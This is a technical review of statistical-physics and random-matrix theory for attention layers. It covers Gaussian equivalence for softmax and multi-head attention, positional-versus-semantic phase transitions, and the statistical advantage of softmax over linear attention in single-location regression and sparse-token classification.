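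Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, points out that different works use the name "Gaussian equivalence" for different claims. An equivalence may concern the spectrum of a feature matrix, the errors of a trained student or a finite set of projections. The results for softmax attention concern the spectrum.

### Why softmax is harder

In the random feature model, the function σ acts on each number separately. Softmax does not. If m_ab is the score of token a with token b, the attention share is

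A_ab = exp(β m_ab) / Σ_c exp(β m_ac)

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the layer favours high scores. The denominator contains all L scores in the row, so changing one score changes every share in that row. The scores are not independent either, because two scores in the same row share a query and two in the same column share a key.

*Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2026) proved an equivalence despite both obstacles. Its attention layer is untrained, with independent Gaussian entries in the query and key matrices. The L tokens are orthogonal, which requires L to be at most the token dimension d. L, d and the width r go to infinity at fixed ratios, while β stays constant.

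The main step concerns the denominator. With this scaling, each score is approximately a standard Gaussian number, so the sum of L exponentials stays close to L times their mean, exp(β²/2). Its relative fluctuations are only slightly larger than 1/√L, uniformly over all rows. One can therefore replace the denominators by a constant, after which softmax does act entry by entry:

L·A_ab ≈ exp(β m_ab − β²/2)

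The recipe for random features now applies. The function on the right has mean 1, its linear coefficient is β and its mean square is exp(β²). The equivalent model is therefore

L·A_ab → 1 + β m_ab + √(exp(β²) − 1 − β²) ξ_ab

with independent Gaussian ξ_ab. At β = 1 the coefficients are 1, 1 and 0.85, and the linear part and the noise are equally strong at β ≈ 1.12. The exponential grows too fast for existing linearisation theorems, so the proof first approximates it by polynomials whose degree increases slowly with d.

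One singular value of A tends to 1 and corresponds to replacing every token with the unweighted average of all tokens. Almost all the others are of order 1/√L. These small values determine how much of the differences between tokens remains, so an untrained attention layer nearly erases those differences.

Earlier work modelled the entries as independent before normalisation, which leads to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard distribution of squared singular values for a matrix with independent entries. For L = d = r and β = 1, with the matrix multiplied by √L, this law would end at 4(e − 1) ≈ 6.9. Hayase and colleagues proved that the true distribution extends further, because the linear part is a product of two random matrices and such products have more widely spread singular values. Their simulations at d = 1,000 agreed closely with the linear model, except for a few additional large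 singular values that the model does not reproduce.

### Where the softmax equivalence may break down

The theorem covers only fixed β. Hayase and colleagues argue heuristically that the equivalence fails when β grows like √(log L). The squared singular values in the bulk of A scale as exp(β²)/L, so they become comparable to the largest one when β² reaches log L. Ignoring constants, this happens at β ≈ 2.6 for a thousand tokens and 3.7 for a million. In the simulations, the second-largest singular value already began to rise near β = 1.

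At very large β, each token attends to a single other token, chosen almost at random. The squared singular values are then the numbers of tokens that chose each target. Random choice predicts a Poisson distribution with mean 1 for these numbers, and the squared singular values followed it closely at β = 50. The Gaussian model does not describe this regime, although trained layers often need sharply selective attention.

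### Several heads and a trained readout

A practical attention layer has several heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. It joins their outputs side by side and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The spectra of the heads' attention matrices do not determine the spectrum of this product. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, October 2026) extends the equivalence to the whole layer, for a fixed number of heads and a fixed β.

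Their proof treats each row of scores as a whole. Given the keys, the scores of one token with all the others form a Gaussian vector with covariance KKᵀ/r, where K is the matrix of keys. The rows of different tokens are independent. After applying the exponential, one can replace each row with a Gaussian row whose covariance is β²KKᵀ/r plus (exp(β²) − 1 − β²) times the identity. The proof uses only the randomness of the queries, so the value and output matrices can depend on the keys, or even equal them, as long as they are independent of the queries and not too large.

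Hayase and Karakida compared the two spectra at the dimensions of seven published models, using random weights and orthogonal inputs instead of the real ones. The average relative distance between corresponding eigenvalues ranged from 0.24% to 2.82%. At GPT-3's dimensions, with 96 heads and 2,048 tokens, it was 0.62%.

The spectrum also determines how well a student learns on top of the frozen layer. Let F be the layer's output for one sequence, rescaled to have a fixed average size. A teacher with random coefficients labels the L tokens as a noisy linear function of the rows of F, and the student estimates the coefficients by ridge regression. If γ is the output width divided by L and σ² the noise variance, the mean squared error of the coefficients tends to

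error = 1 − 1/γ + ∫ (λ²/γ + σ²x) / (x + λ)² dν(x)

where ν is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues x of FFᵀ. A direction with large x costs little. If x is small but not zero, the student can barely see the teacher's signal along that direction and amplifies the label noise when it tries to recover it.

This produces peaks in the error. With fixed widths per head and an output width of L/2, adding heads produces one peak, near the point where the total value width equals the output width. If the number of parameters is fixed instead, there are two peaks, where the total value width or the output width equals L. The equivalence also implies that two ways of saving parameters have different effects. Sharing keys and values between heads leaves the limiting spectrum, and therefore the error, unchanged. Setting each head's value matrix equal to its key matrix changes the spectrum. In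 one comparison at equal parameter count, this gave a lower error than sharing keys and values between pairs of heads when there were 8 or more heads, but a higher error when there were 2 or 4.

### A learning curve for a random transformer

After each attention layer, a transformer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that applies a nonlinear function to every token's output. Demir and Doğan (2025) studied the MLP's effect using an equivalent model in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*. The sequence contains L worked examples (x_i, y_i) of a task, where y_i is a nonlinear function of ξ·x_i plus noise and the vector ξ changes from task to task. The model must predict the label of one new input.

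Attention without the softmax reduces the sequence to d(d + 1) numbers, the products of the new input's entries with averages over the examples. An MLP with m random, fixed hidden units processes these numbers, and training fits only its last layer. In the limit, L/d, n/d², m/n and the ratio of the number of training tasks to d stay fixed.

Each hidden unit again receives an approximately Gaussian input, but the equivalent model keeps more than a constant and a linear term. It replaces the activation with a finite-degree polynomial plus Gaussian noise. Demir and Doğan state the equivalence as a theorem but omit the proof, which they expect to follow an existing one for two-layer networks. The evidence in the paper is therefore numerical. At d = 80, averaged over 20 runs, the polynomial model and the transformer had matching errors over a range of training set sizes, context lengths and hidden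 widths.

When the target function was a ReLU, an MLP with ReLU units had a lower error than attention alone at every n, while tanh units helped little or not at all. The gain became substantial only once the context was longer than about d examples. As the hidden width m grew, the error fell, rose to a peak near m = n, and then fell again (double descent). Stronger regularisation flattened the peak. The theory takes a different form when attention itself is trained, as a later section explains.

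### When a pairwise score is Gaussian

Gaussian equivalence for whole matrices needs long sequences. If L stays finite and the weights are wide, there is a simpler statement about individual scores. A score x·S·x′ between two independent Gaussian tokens is a sum over the singular values s_k of S:

x·S·x′ = Σ_k s_k g_k g′_k

where the g_k and g′_k are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Whether this sum is Gaussian depends on how many terms contribute. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is

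3 + 6 Σ_k s_k⁴ / (Σ_k s_k²)² ≤ 3 + 6 (‖S‖op / ‖S‖F)²

Here the operator norm ‖S‖op is the largest singular value of S, and the Frobenius norm ‖S‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A Gaussian variable has kurtosis 3. By a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, a quadratic expression in Gaussian variables converges to a Gaussian if its kurtosis approaches 3. The score is therefore Gaussian in the limit if no single direction dominates S, meaning that ‖S‖op/‖S‖F tends to 0.

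If S has rank one, the score is a product of two Gaussian variables, with kurtosis 9 for any d. With r equal singular values, the kurtosis is 3 + 6/r, or 3.06 at r = 100. This is why the theory of narrow attention in the previous section had to be written in terms of the projections H, while a theory of wide attention can be written in terms of the scores.

Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, proved the joint version. They consider any fixed number of scores x_a·S·x_b/√d, for several tokens and several matrices S, and assume that ‖S‖op/‖S‖F tends to zero for each matrix. The scores then become jointly Gaussian, and traces determine their means and covariances. For independent tokens, the rules are:

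- A score between two different tokens has mean 0 and variance Tr(SSᵀ)/d.
- The scores of the same two tokens under two matrices S and S⋆ have covariance Tr(S S⋆ᵀ)/d.
- The score of a token with itself has mean Tr(S)/√d and variance [Tr(SSᵀ) + Tr(S²)]/d.

In tied attention, where S = WWᵀ, the trace is typically of order d, so the mean in the last case diverges and one has to subtract it. For a student S and a teacher S⋆, the expected loss on new sequences then depends on a few traces instead of about d² weights. The theorem also covers networks with several attention layers and heads, because Xu and colleagues write them as functions of finitely many such scores. It applies to given weights, and describing how the weights change during training requires a larger set of quantities.

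### The failure at quadratic scaling

The argument for random features depended on p being proportional to d. If p is of order d², the quadratic term of the covariance no longer vanishes. Its fluctuating entries are still of order 1/d, but the matrix is now large enough that they produce singular values of order one. A student with n of order d² examples can then learn quadratic functions of the input. Full-width attention also requires this number of examples.

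Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, showed in December 2025 that plain Gaussian equivalence can give wrong errors in this regime. Their simplest example is a student that fits a quadratic function x·B·x, up to a constant, to the target

t = ((u·x)² − 1) / √2

where u is a fixed unit vector. The target is itself a quadratic form, with the rank-one matrix uuᵀ. After ridge regression, the student's matrix B consists of a multiple of uuᵀ and a remainder in which no direction dominates. The remainder contributes a Gaussian term to the prediction, but the rank-one part contributes a multiple of t, which is not Gaussian. As with the rank-one score, the limit d → ∞ does not help.

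The Gaussian replacement has the correct mean and covariance, so it gives the correct error if both the training loss and the test loss are quadratic. Other losses depend on the shape of the distribution. For example, the target t is positive for 32% of inputs, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive for 50%, which matters if the student has to predict the sign. In simulations with ReLU features at d = 50, the Gaussian model became inaccurate when Wen and colleagues replaced either the training loss or the test loss with a classification loss. It remained accurate for a target with random polynomial coefficients, whose matrix has no dominant direction.

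Their repair is to treat the special direction exactly and replace only the rest. For the target above, the conditional Gaussian model is

σ(w_j·x) → μ₀ + μ₁ (w_j·u)(u·x) + μ₂ (w_j·u)² t + Gaussian remainder

where μ₂ = E[σ(G)(G² − 1)]/√2 is the quadratic coefficient of the activation. If the target depends on s directions, the model keeps their s(s + 1)/2 quadratic combinations as non-Gaussian features. This number stays finite as d grows, so the model remains solvable.

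Wen and colleagues proved that the training error of the random feature model converges to that of the conditional model. The proof replaces the training examples one at a time and bounds the change in the minimum loss at each step. It requires Gaussian inputs, a convex and smooth loss, some regularisation and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly with d. They describe this condition on the coefficient as technical. Their theorem for the test error also requires more curvature in the loss and a regularity condition on the conditional model.

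The difference shows in the number of features a classifier needs to fit all its training labels. In simulations at d = 50 with n = 0.45 d², the conditional model predicted this threshold closely, while the plain Gaussian model predicted the wrong value. When p and n grow faster than d², higher-degree polynomials of u·x are no longer negligible, and the conditional model has to keep them as well.

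## When does an attention layer learn content rather than position?

An attention layer can weight tokens by their position in the sequence, which Cui and colleagues call the positional mechanism, or by their content, which they call the semantic mechanism. They built a narrow attention model and used equations for the trained students to determine which mechanism gives the lower training loss. The mechanism with the lower loss switches abruptly as the amount of training data varies.

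### A teacher that uses both mechanisms

The teacher mixes two attention matrices:

y = [ (1 − ω) softmax( X w⋆ w⋆ᵀ Xᵀ / d ) + ω A ] X

The first matrix depends only on the tokens, and the second, A, is a fixed L × L matrix that depends only on their positions. The number ω sets the proportions of the two, from a purely semantic task at ω = 0 to a purely positional one at ω = 1. The student is the tied attention layer from the first section with width 1, so it has a single weight vector w. It adds the positional encodings P to the tokens.

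In the main example, sequences have two tokens with independent Gaussian entries of variance 0.25, and w⋆ is a random Gaussian vector. The matrix A has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. The two rows of P are p and −p, so the student can express position only through p. The student can match the teacher at ω = 0 by setting w = w⋆, but it cannot do so exactly for ω between 0 and 1, because a single softmax cannot reproduce a weighted sum of a softmax and a constant.

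### Two ways to fit the data

Two order parameters describe what the student has learned:

θ = w·w⋆ / d  and  m = w·p / √d

The first is the overlap with the teacher's weights, and the second is the overlap with the positional vector. They are scaled differently because p has a length of order one, while w⋆ has a length of order √d.

For two tokens, a short calculation shows how the overlaps affect attention. Let h₁ and h₂ be the projections x₁·w/√d and x₂·w/√d. The positional encodings shift them to h₁ + m and h₂ − m. The logarithm of the ratio between the first token's attention to itself and its attention to the second token is then

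(h₁ + m)(h₁ − h₂ + 2m) = h₁(h₁ − h₂) + m(3h₁ − h₂) + 2m²

The first term on the right has the same form as the teacher's semantic part. The last term is constant, and m = 0.45 alone would give shares of 0.60 and 0.40, the values in A. The middle term appears only when the student uses position and content together. It changes sign when h₁ and h₂ do, but the teacher's attention matrix is unchanged when all its projections change sign. A student that combines the two mechanisms therefore adds a fluctuation that is absent from the labels.

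This fits what Cui and colleagues found when they solved the equations numerically. Two solutions matter:

- In the positional solution, m is positive and θ is zero.
- In the semantic solution, θ is positive and m is zero.

The positional solution still depends somewhat on content. A weight vector that points along p also multiplies the tokens themselves, so h₁ and h₂ are not zero. If p has length 1, their typical size is half of m. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines an attention head as acting positionally on an input if permuting the key vectors leaves its scores unchanged. The positional solution meets this stricter definition only approximately.

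### The critical amount of data

For a wide range of ω, the positional solution has the lower training loss when the sample complexity n/d is below a critical value α_c, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. At α_c the global minimum switches from the positional to the semantic solution, so m drops to zero and θ jumps to a positive value. This is a first-order phase transition. The lowest training loss does not jump, because the loss curves of the two solutions cross at α_c.

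An intuitive reason for the order is that p is part of the student's architecture. To use position, the student only has to set the strength m, while to use content it has to find a direction with d unknown entries. The threshold generally rises with ω because the semantic part of the labels becomes weaker. The variance of the teacher's attention shares, which comes entirely from content, is proportional to (1 − ω)², so it falls by about half when ω goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

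The result depends on the replica-symmetric equations described earlier and on the assumption that message passing converges, so it is not a theorem. The evidence that the lower of the two solutions is the global minimum is a numerical search, which found no solution with a lower training loss.

### Experiments that start next to the answer

To test the predictions, Cui and colleagues trained the attention layer at d = 1,000 and ω = 0.3. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training sequences at every step. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and they averaged each point over 24 random instances of the problem. They started one set of runs at the positional vector p and another at the teacher's weights w⋆.

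The two sets ended in different minima. The difference between their final training losses changed sign close to the predicted α_c, and the overlaps and test errors agreed well with the theory. Repeating the comparison for ω between about 0.1 and 0.5 and n/d up to 2 gave a boundary that followed the predicted curve.

These runs confirm that both minima exist and that the theory ranks them correctly, but they cannot show that training finds the better one. A practitioner could initialize the student at p, which is part of its architecture, but could not initialize it at w⋆ without already knowing the solution.

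The same two starting points also served to test several changes to the model. There Cui and colleagues compared training losses without new theoretical predictions:

| Change to the model | Effect on the transition |
|---|---|
| Correlated tokens | Moved to larger n/d |
| Separate query and key weights | Moved to larger n/d |
| Trainable d × d value matrix | Stayed at about the same place |
| Student of width 2 | Remained, with noisier results |

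Starting the width-2 student with one column at p and the other at w⋆ worked about as well as the better of the two pure starts. With a different matrix A, whose larger entries lie off the diagonal, the pattern was similar but the thresholds changed.

### A linear layer that knows only positions

Cui and colleagues also asked how much the semantic mechanism improves predictions. Their baseline is the linear layer f(X) = BX, whose trainable L × L matrix B mixes tokens based only on their positions.

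For two tokens, B has four entries, and thousands of sequences determine them almost perfectly. In the limit of large d, B equals the average of the teacher's attention matrix at any positive n/d. The test error per token and dimension is then the part of the teacher that varies with content:

error = (σ²/L) Σ_{a,b} Var( A⋆_ab )

where A⋆ is the teacher's full attention matrix and σ² the variance of the token entries. For ω = 0.3 and the values above, this comes to about 0.002. The average squared entry of a label is about 0.13, so a layer that ignores content leaves only about 1.5% of the label unexplained.

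The linear layer has lower test error than the attention layer whenever attention uses the positional solution. This is plausible because the student's positional weights add content to the scores as noise. After the transition, the attention layer's test error drops noticeably, but it falls below the linear layer's only above a second threshold, α_l. At ω = 0.3 both thresholds lie below n/d = 2.

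In every setting that Cui and colleagues examined, α_l was at least as large as α_c. When α lies between the two, the semantic mechanism already gives attention its best fit to the training data, but attention still predicts worse than a baseline with four fixed numbers. The overlap θ is positive in this range, but w remains too far from w⋆ for content to help attention beat the baseline.

### What happens from a random start

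Without knowledge of w⋆, training usually starts from random weights, whose overlaps with both w⋆ and p are close to zero. Cui and colleagues trained from such weights with Adam at n/d = 2 and ω = 0.3, where the semantic minimum is lower than the positional one. Of 140 runs at d = 100, some ended in the semantic minimum and others in the positional one. At larger d, training reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and in many runs it reached neither.

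Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) explained part of this behaviour for almost the same teacher in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*. They replaced A with the matrix softmax of (a², −a²; −a², a²), where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, each token puts 0.88 of its attention on itself. The student sees each training sequence only once, and its weight vector keeps a fixed length. With small steps, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the slope of the expected loss, which depends only on the weight vector's overlaps with w⋆ and p.

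At zero overlap this slope vanishes, but the surface curves downward. The steepest downward direction determines where a run goes first, and the run then usually settles in the minimum on that side. That minimum need not be the lowest. Depending on ω and a, Arnaboldi and colleagues found six cases:

| Minima of the expected loss | Lowest minimum | Where SGD ends at large d |
|---|---|---|
| Positional only | Positional | Positional |
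| Both | Positional | Positional |
| Both | Semantic | Positional |
| Both | Semantic | Semantic |
| Semantic only | Semantic | Semantic, after first moving towards p |
| Semantic only | Semantic | Semantic |

At a = 1 and ω = 0.67, for example, the semantic minimum is lower, but the steepest direction points to the positional one. Most simulated runs at d = 1,000 ended in the positional minimum, though some reached the semantic one because d was finite. Arnaboldi and colleagues predicted that SGD switches from reaching the semantic minimum to reaching the positional one as ω rises past about 0.64. The frequencies measured over 64 runs agreed well with this value. The switch was more gradual at d = 100, and they expect it to become a sharp step as d grows.

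More data would not correct the student's choice in the third case of the table. The student already has unlimited data, with a new sequence at every step, and the positional minimum still traps it. The threshold α_c is therefore the amount of data at which the semantic solution becomes the best fit, which differs from the amount at which a randomly initialised student learns it. A later section covers gradient descent in other attention models.

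### A teacher without the jump

The transition also depends on how the teacher combines position and content. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe an alternative in which the teacher adds its positional vectors to the tokens before the softmax, just as the student does. The teacher's weight vector combines p with a direction orthogonal to it, in proportions set by ω. The lowest minimum then moves smoothly from semantic to positional as ω increases. They leave numerical experiments on this version to future work.

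The formula for the two-token student suggests why. This teacher produces the same middle term, m(3h₁ − h₂), as a student that uses both mechanisms. Mixing the mechanisms no longer adds an error, so the best student can have both overlaps at once. In the original model, the teacher adds the two attention matrices after the softmax, and the best student can have only one of the overlaps.

Networks that solve a task exactly can nevertheless do so through two separate mechanisms. Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to report, for each letter in a 15-letter sequence, how often that letter occurs. They obtained two versions by fixing some weights at zero during training. In the positional version, each letter gave itself about 42% of the attention and spread the rest almost evenly, whatever the sequence contained. In the semantic version, identical letters attended strongly to each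 other. Both were more than 99.8% accurate on 15,000 test sequences.

They then released the frozen weights, added a little noise and trained each network for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and each kept its mechanism. This is good evidence that the two versions lie in separate stable regions of the loss. But the networks reached those regions with some weights frozen, so we can't tell from this experiment which version ordinary training would favour. Because the two versions were nearly equally accurate, test accuracy alone would not show which mechanism a network uses.

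### Sudden changes in data and in training time

The jump at α_c in Cui and colleagues' theory occurs as n/d varies. Each value of n/d corresponds to a separate student at the minimum of its own training loss, and the theory does not follow any student over time. The jump therefore does not describe the abrupt appearance of attention patterns that researchers often see while a language model trains.

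The fifth case in the table of SGD outcomes comes closer to a sudden change during training. The expected loss has only a semantic minimum, but the steepest initial direction points towards p. In simulations, the student first aligned with p, which made its attention positional. It stayed in a flat region there for a long time and then moved to the semantic solution, although the kind of training data did not change. This happens only for some values of ω and a.

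In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that the attention pattern jumps as the amount of training data increases, and that ordinary training does reproduce this jump. In their task, the correct output at each position is the preceding token, so the teacher's attention matrix is a shift by one place. Both this pattern and its main competitor, uniform attention to all tokens, are positional. For softmax attention, their Bayesian theory predicts that the most probable pattern changes from uniform to shifted at about 300 training sequences, where two minima of the theory's effective loss are equally deep, as at α_c. Networks trained with Adam on different numbers of sequences jumped at the predicted number, and all the softmax runs reached the global minimum.

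The theory assumes a very large token dimension and strong label noise. Its success nevertheless shows that a change in the lowest minimum can be visible without a special starting point. The outcome may differ from that of Cui and colleagues' model because the copying task does not require the student to find a hidden direction among d possible ones.

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) follows heads during training in a controlled setting, using "symbolic" to mean roughly what "semantic" means here. On both of its tasks, the highest accuracy coincided with heads that were purely positional or purely symbolic. This resembles the theory's two solutions, in each of which one overlap is zero, but the result does not show whether the change between them is abrupt.

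Lavie and colleagues argue that the start of copying cannot be predicted from what one can observe in the network, because the transition is first-order. In Cui and colleagues' model, the transition could in principle be predicted by extrapolating the gap between the training losses of the two minima, which shrinks steadily as n/d approaches α_c. However, measuring this gap requires a network in each minimum, and in their experiments the only reliable way to reach the semantic minimum was to start at the teacher's weights.

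## What does softmax attention gain over linear attention?

In the positional-semantic model of the previous section, a layer that ignored content left only about 1.5% of the label unexplained, so attending to content could explain little more. A fairer test of attention needs a task where the output depends on finding the right token. Theorists have used such a task to compare softmax with simpler functions, mainly linear attention, which uses the scores directly as token weights.

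### One token decides the label

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced single-location regression in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. Each sequence has L Gaussian tokens. One of them, at a random position a⋆, is shifted along a hidden direction k⋆, and the label is that token's projection on a second hidden direction v⋆:

x_a = z_a for a ≠ a⋆,  x_a⋆ = √ν k⋆ + z_a⋆,  y = x_a⋆·v⋆ + noise

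The entries of z_a are standard Gaussian, and k⋆ and v⋆ are orthogonal unit vectors. The relevant token's projection on k⋆ is on average √ν standard deviations higher than that of the other tokens, where ν is the signal strength. Its position a⋆ changes from sequence to sequence, and the student never observes it. Marion and colleagues motivate the task with sentiment analysis, where changing a single word can reverse the label.

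A linear model on the flattened input fails, for example, when each token has two entries, a flag and a value, and the label is the value of the token whose flag is 3.

| First token | Second token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| (3, −1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (3, −1) | −1 |
| (0, −1) | (3, 1) | 1 |

The label equals the first token's value in the first two rows and the second token's value in the last two. A linear model has one fixed weight for each of the four entries. To fit the first two rows, the weight on the first value must be 1 higher than the weight on the second, but to fit the last two it must be 1 lower, so the best the model can do is predict 0 for every row. An attention layer that scores tokens by their flags gives the flagged token a share of 0.95 and the unflagged token 0.05. It predicts ±0.91, with the correct sign in all four rows.

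When the tokens are Gaussian, the relevant token is equally likely to be at any position, and the labels have no noise, the best linear model has an error of 1 − 1/L by Marion and colleagues' formula, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0. The best linear model averages all L tokens' projections on v⋆, but the label depends on only one of them. With ten tokens, it explains a tenth of the label's variance.

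The attention student has two trainable vectors, k and v:

f(X) = Σ_a σ_a (x_a·v),  where σ = softmax(Xk)

This is the output of an ordinary attention layer for one fixed query, such as the extra token some language models add to a text to collect information for classification.

### Softmax as a probability over positions

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that the softmax student can reach the Bayes risk, the lowest error possible for someone who knows k⋆ and v⋆ but not the position a⋆. The Bayes-optimal error of earlier sections differs because the statistician there has to learn the hidden weights from n examples.

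The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Shifting a token by √ν k⋆ multiplies its probability density by exp(√ν x·k⋆ − ν/2). All positions are equally likely beforehand, so after seeing the sequence their probabilities are

P(a⋆ = a | X) = exp(√ν x_a·k⋆) / Σ_b exp(√ν x_b·k⋆)

which is a softmax. The best prediction is the average of the tokens' projections on v⋆, weighted by these probabilities. An attention layer with k = √ν k⋆ and v = v⋆ computes exactly that average.

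Linear attention uses σ_a = 1 + x_a·k. For a fixed L and no label noise, its lowest error is

L(L − 1) / ( L² + ν(L − 1) )

Evaluating both errors for two tokens gives:

| Shift √ν | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

As ν grows, the error of linear attention falls like 1/ν, while the error of softmax attention falls exponentially. Linear attention gives each irrelevant token a weight proportional to its random score, whereas the exponential function in softmax makes those weights tiny.

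The formula for linear attention assumes that k and v do not overlap with each other or with the wrong hidden direction. Duranthon and colleagues numerically found other minima that violate this assumption, but those minima had higher errors.

The gap is larger when the teacher picks, from L unshifted Gaussian tokens, the one with the highest projection on k⋆. The softmax error then approaches zero for every L as the norm of the student's k grows. Linear attention has an error of 0.34 for two tokens, 0.66 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred.

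Softmax is optimal for this task because the log-odds between two positions are proportional to the difference of their scores. If the relevant token had a different variance from the others, the log-odds would also contain squared terms, and a softmax of linear scores would not give the exact probabilities.

### What an activation function needs

Duranthon and colleagues also minimised the error numerically for two other activations. One applies 1 + erf(c + h) to each score h separately, where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and c is trainable. The other is softmax with the exponential replaced by softplus, log(1 + eʰ). Both had errors between those of linear attention and softmax. Three properties explain most of the differences.

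**Normalisation across tokens.** Softmax weights sum to one at every sequence length, while linear and erf attention must use one scale for all lengths. Suppose ν = 0, so that the tokens carry no information about the position, and L is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best prediction is the average of the projections on v⋆. Softmax can compute this average for every length, with an error of 1 − E[1/L] = 0.39, while linear attention has an error of 1 − 1/E[L] = 0.50. Varying the length also hurt the erf activation in the numerical comparison, but not softplus.

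Softmax benefits from the fast growth of the exponential. Softplus grows only linearly for large scores, so many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh the relevant one. The gap between softplus and softmax widened as the sequence length L increased.

**A nonzero average activation helps learning start.** If the activation is odd (σ(−h) = −σ(h)), the gradient towards k⋆ and v⋆ vanishes at a random start, and the model needs more data to start learning. The linear and erf versions include the constant 1 to avoid this. For linear attention, the constant also lowers the best possible error, for example from 1 to 1 − 1/L at ν = 0.

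### When softmax needs several heads

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a variant of the task in which softmax is no longer optimal. The relevant token can stand out along any of several hidden directions, and the student averages the outputs of several heads. Each head can learn one direction, but its attention weights still sum to one when no token in the sequence stands out along that direction, which adds noise to the average.

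In an example with ten tokens and two heads, the first head scores the relevant token 4 and the others 0, and the second scores every token 0. Softmax applied to each head separately gives the relevant token shares of 0.86 and 0.10, which average to 0.48. Sagitova and colleagues propose Bayes-softmax, which instead divides by the sum of exponentials over all tokens and heads. This raises the relevant token's share to 0.76, because the head with low scores counts for less.

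The reason is again Bayes' rule. If the direction is unknown, the probability of a position is a sum over directions, with a single denominator for all combinations of position and direction. Sagitova and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax is generally suboptimal in this setting and that Bayes-softmax reaches the Bayes risk. Giving each head a fixed trainable weight helps only partly, because the useful head changes from one sequence to the next.

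### Learning from a finite number of sequences

The comparisons above assume unlimited data. For n proportional to d, Duranthon and colleagues derived a formula for the trained student's test error, but it is not proved because it relies on the replica method with the replica-symmetric assumption. They compared it with the test error of students trained from random weights on sequences of three tokens, with √(nd) = 10,000. They chose the penalties on k and v separately for each activation to minimize test error.

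Theory and simulation agreed closely, and softmax had a lower test error than linear attention at every n/d and signal strength tested. For example, when the teacher picks the highest-scoring of three tokens, linear attention's test error cannot fall below 0.43 even with unlimited data, whereas softmax's falls to zero. At finite n/d, softmax does not reach the Bayes-optimal error, but the gap closes as n/d grows. Some runs with weak penalties disagreed with the theory. In one such case, starting the student at the teacher's weights restored the agreement, so training from random weights had missed the global minimum.

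If the labels have no noise, the Bayes-optimal student can recover v⋆ exactly once n/d exceeds 1. Ordinary noiseless regression needs the same number of examples, even though the student here isn't told which tokens are relevant. During training, the student can use the labels to locate these tokens, since a rough estimate of v⋆ predicts the label best from the correct token. Recovery is possible even at ν = 0, although the student then still has to guess the position in a new sequence.

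Between n/d = 1 and a second threshold, the best known fast algorithms fall short of this optimum, as they do for the ±1 perceptron. This range widens for longer sequences and narrows for stronger signals. Duranthon and colleagues suggest that sparsity causes the gap, because a fraction (L − 1)/L of the correct weights would be zero for a flattened sequence, and similar gaps occur in other problems with sparse unknowns.

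### Long sequences and the random energy model

As L grows, the relevant token competes with more irrelevant ones, and the softmax denominator becomes a sum of many exponentials of random numbers. Such sums appear in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980 as a simplified disordered magnet. Every state in the model has an independent Gaussian energy.

If L scores h_a are standard Gaussian and the inverse temperature β is below √(2 log L), a very large number of terms contribute to the sum Σ_a exp(βh_a), which is close to L exp(β²/2). When β is above √(2 log L), the few highest scores supply most of the sum, a change physicists call condensation.

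*Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (Dohmatob, 2025) uses ideas from this model to analyse single-location regression with the full softmax. It gives exact formulas for the expected error in terms of the overlaps between the student's weights and the teacher's, and proves that gradient descent converges to the teacher's directions under broad conditions.

The random energy model also provides an estimate of how strong the signal has to be. The relevant token contributes about exp(β√ν) to the denominator and all the others together about L exp(β²/2). The relevant token therefore dominates if

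√ν > log L / β + β/2

The right-hand side is smallest at β = √(2 log L), where it equals √(2 log L). This is roughly the highest score that L irrelevant tokens reach by chance. A shift of √ν therefore lets softmax pick out one token among about exp(ν/2), which is around 90 tokens for a shift of 3, 3,000 for a shift of 4 and 270,000 for a shift of 5. Beyond that length, the attention on the relevant token tends to zero.

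### Detecting a weak signal in a few tokens

Classification needs a similar ability when only some sequences contain a signal. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a lesion in a medical scan. In its model, negative sequences are pure Gaussian noise. In positive sequences, R of the L tokens, at random positions, are shifted by θ along a hidden unit vector ξ.

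Barnfield and colleagues compare attention with two linear classifiers, one applied to the flattened sequence and the other to the average of the tokens. Averaging reduces the signal to θR/L and the noise along ξ to 1/√L, so the accuracy of the second classifier depends on the ratio θR/√L. They proved that, for long sequences, both linear classifiers become perfect if this ratio goes to infinity and do no better than always guessing the more common class if it goes to zero. With a fixed number R of signal tokens, θ must therefore grow faster than √L for the linear classifiers to become perfect. For attention with the best weights, a θ of order log L is enough.

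For L = 10,000, √L is 100 and log L is about 9.2. If θ = 9.2, R = 1 and half the sequences are positive, the averaging classifier misclassifies 48% of sequences. Attention can do far better, because the largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian draws is typically only about 3.9, well below θ. The random energy estimate suggests that a θ slightly above √(2 log L) would suffice with a well-chosen temperature, which is a weaker condition than the theorem's.

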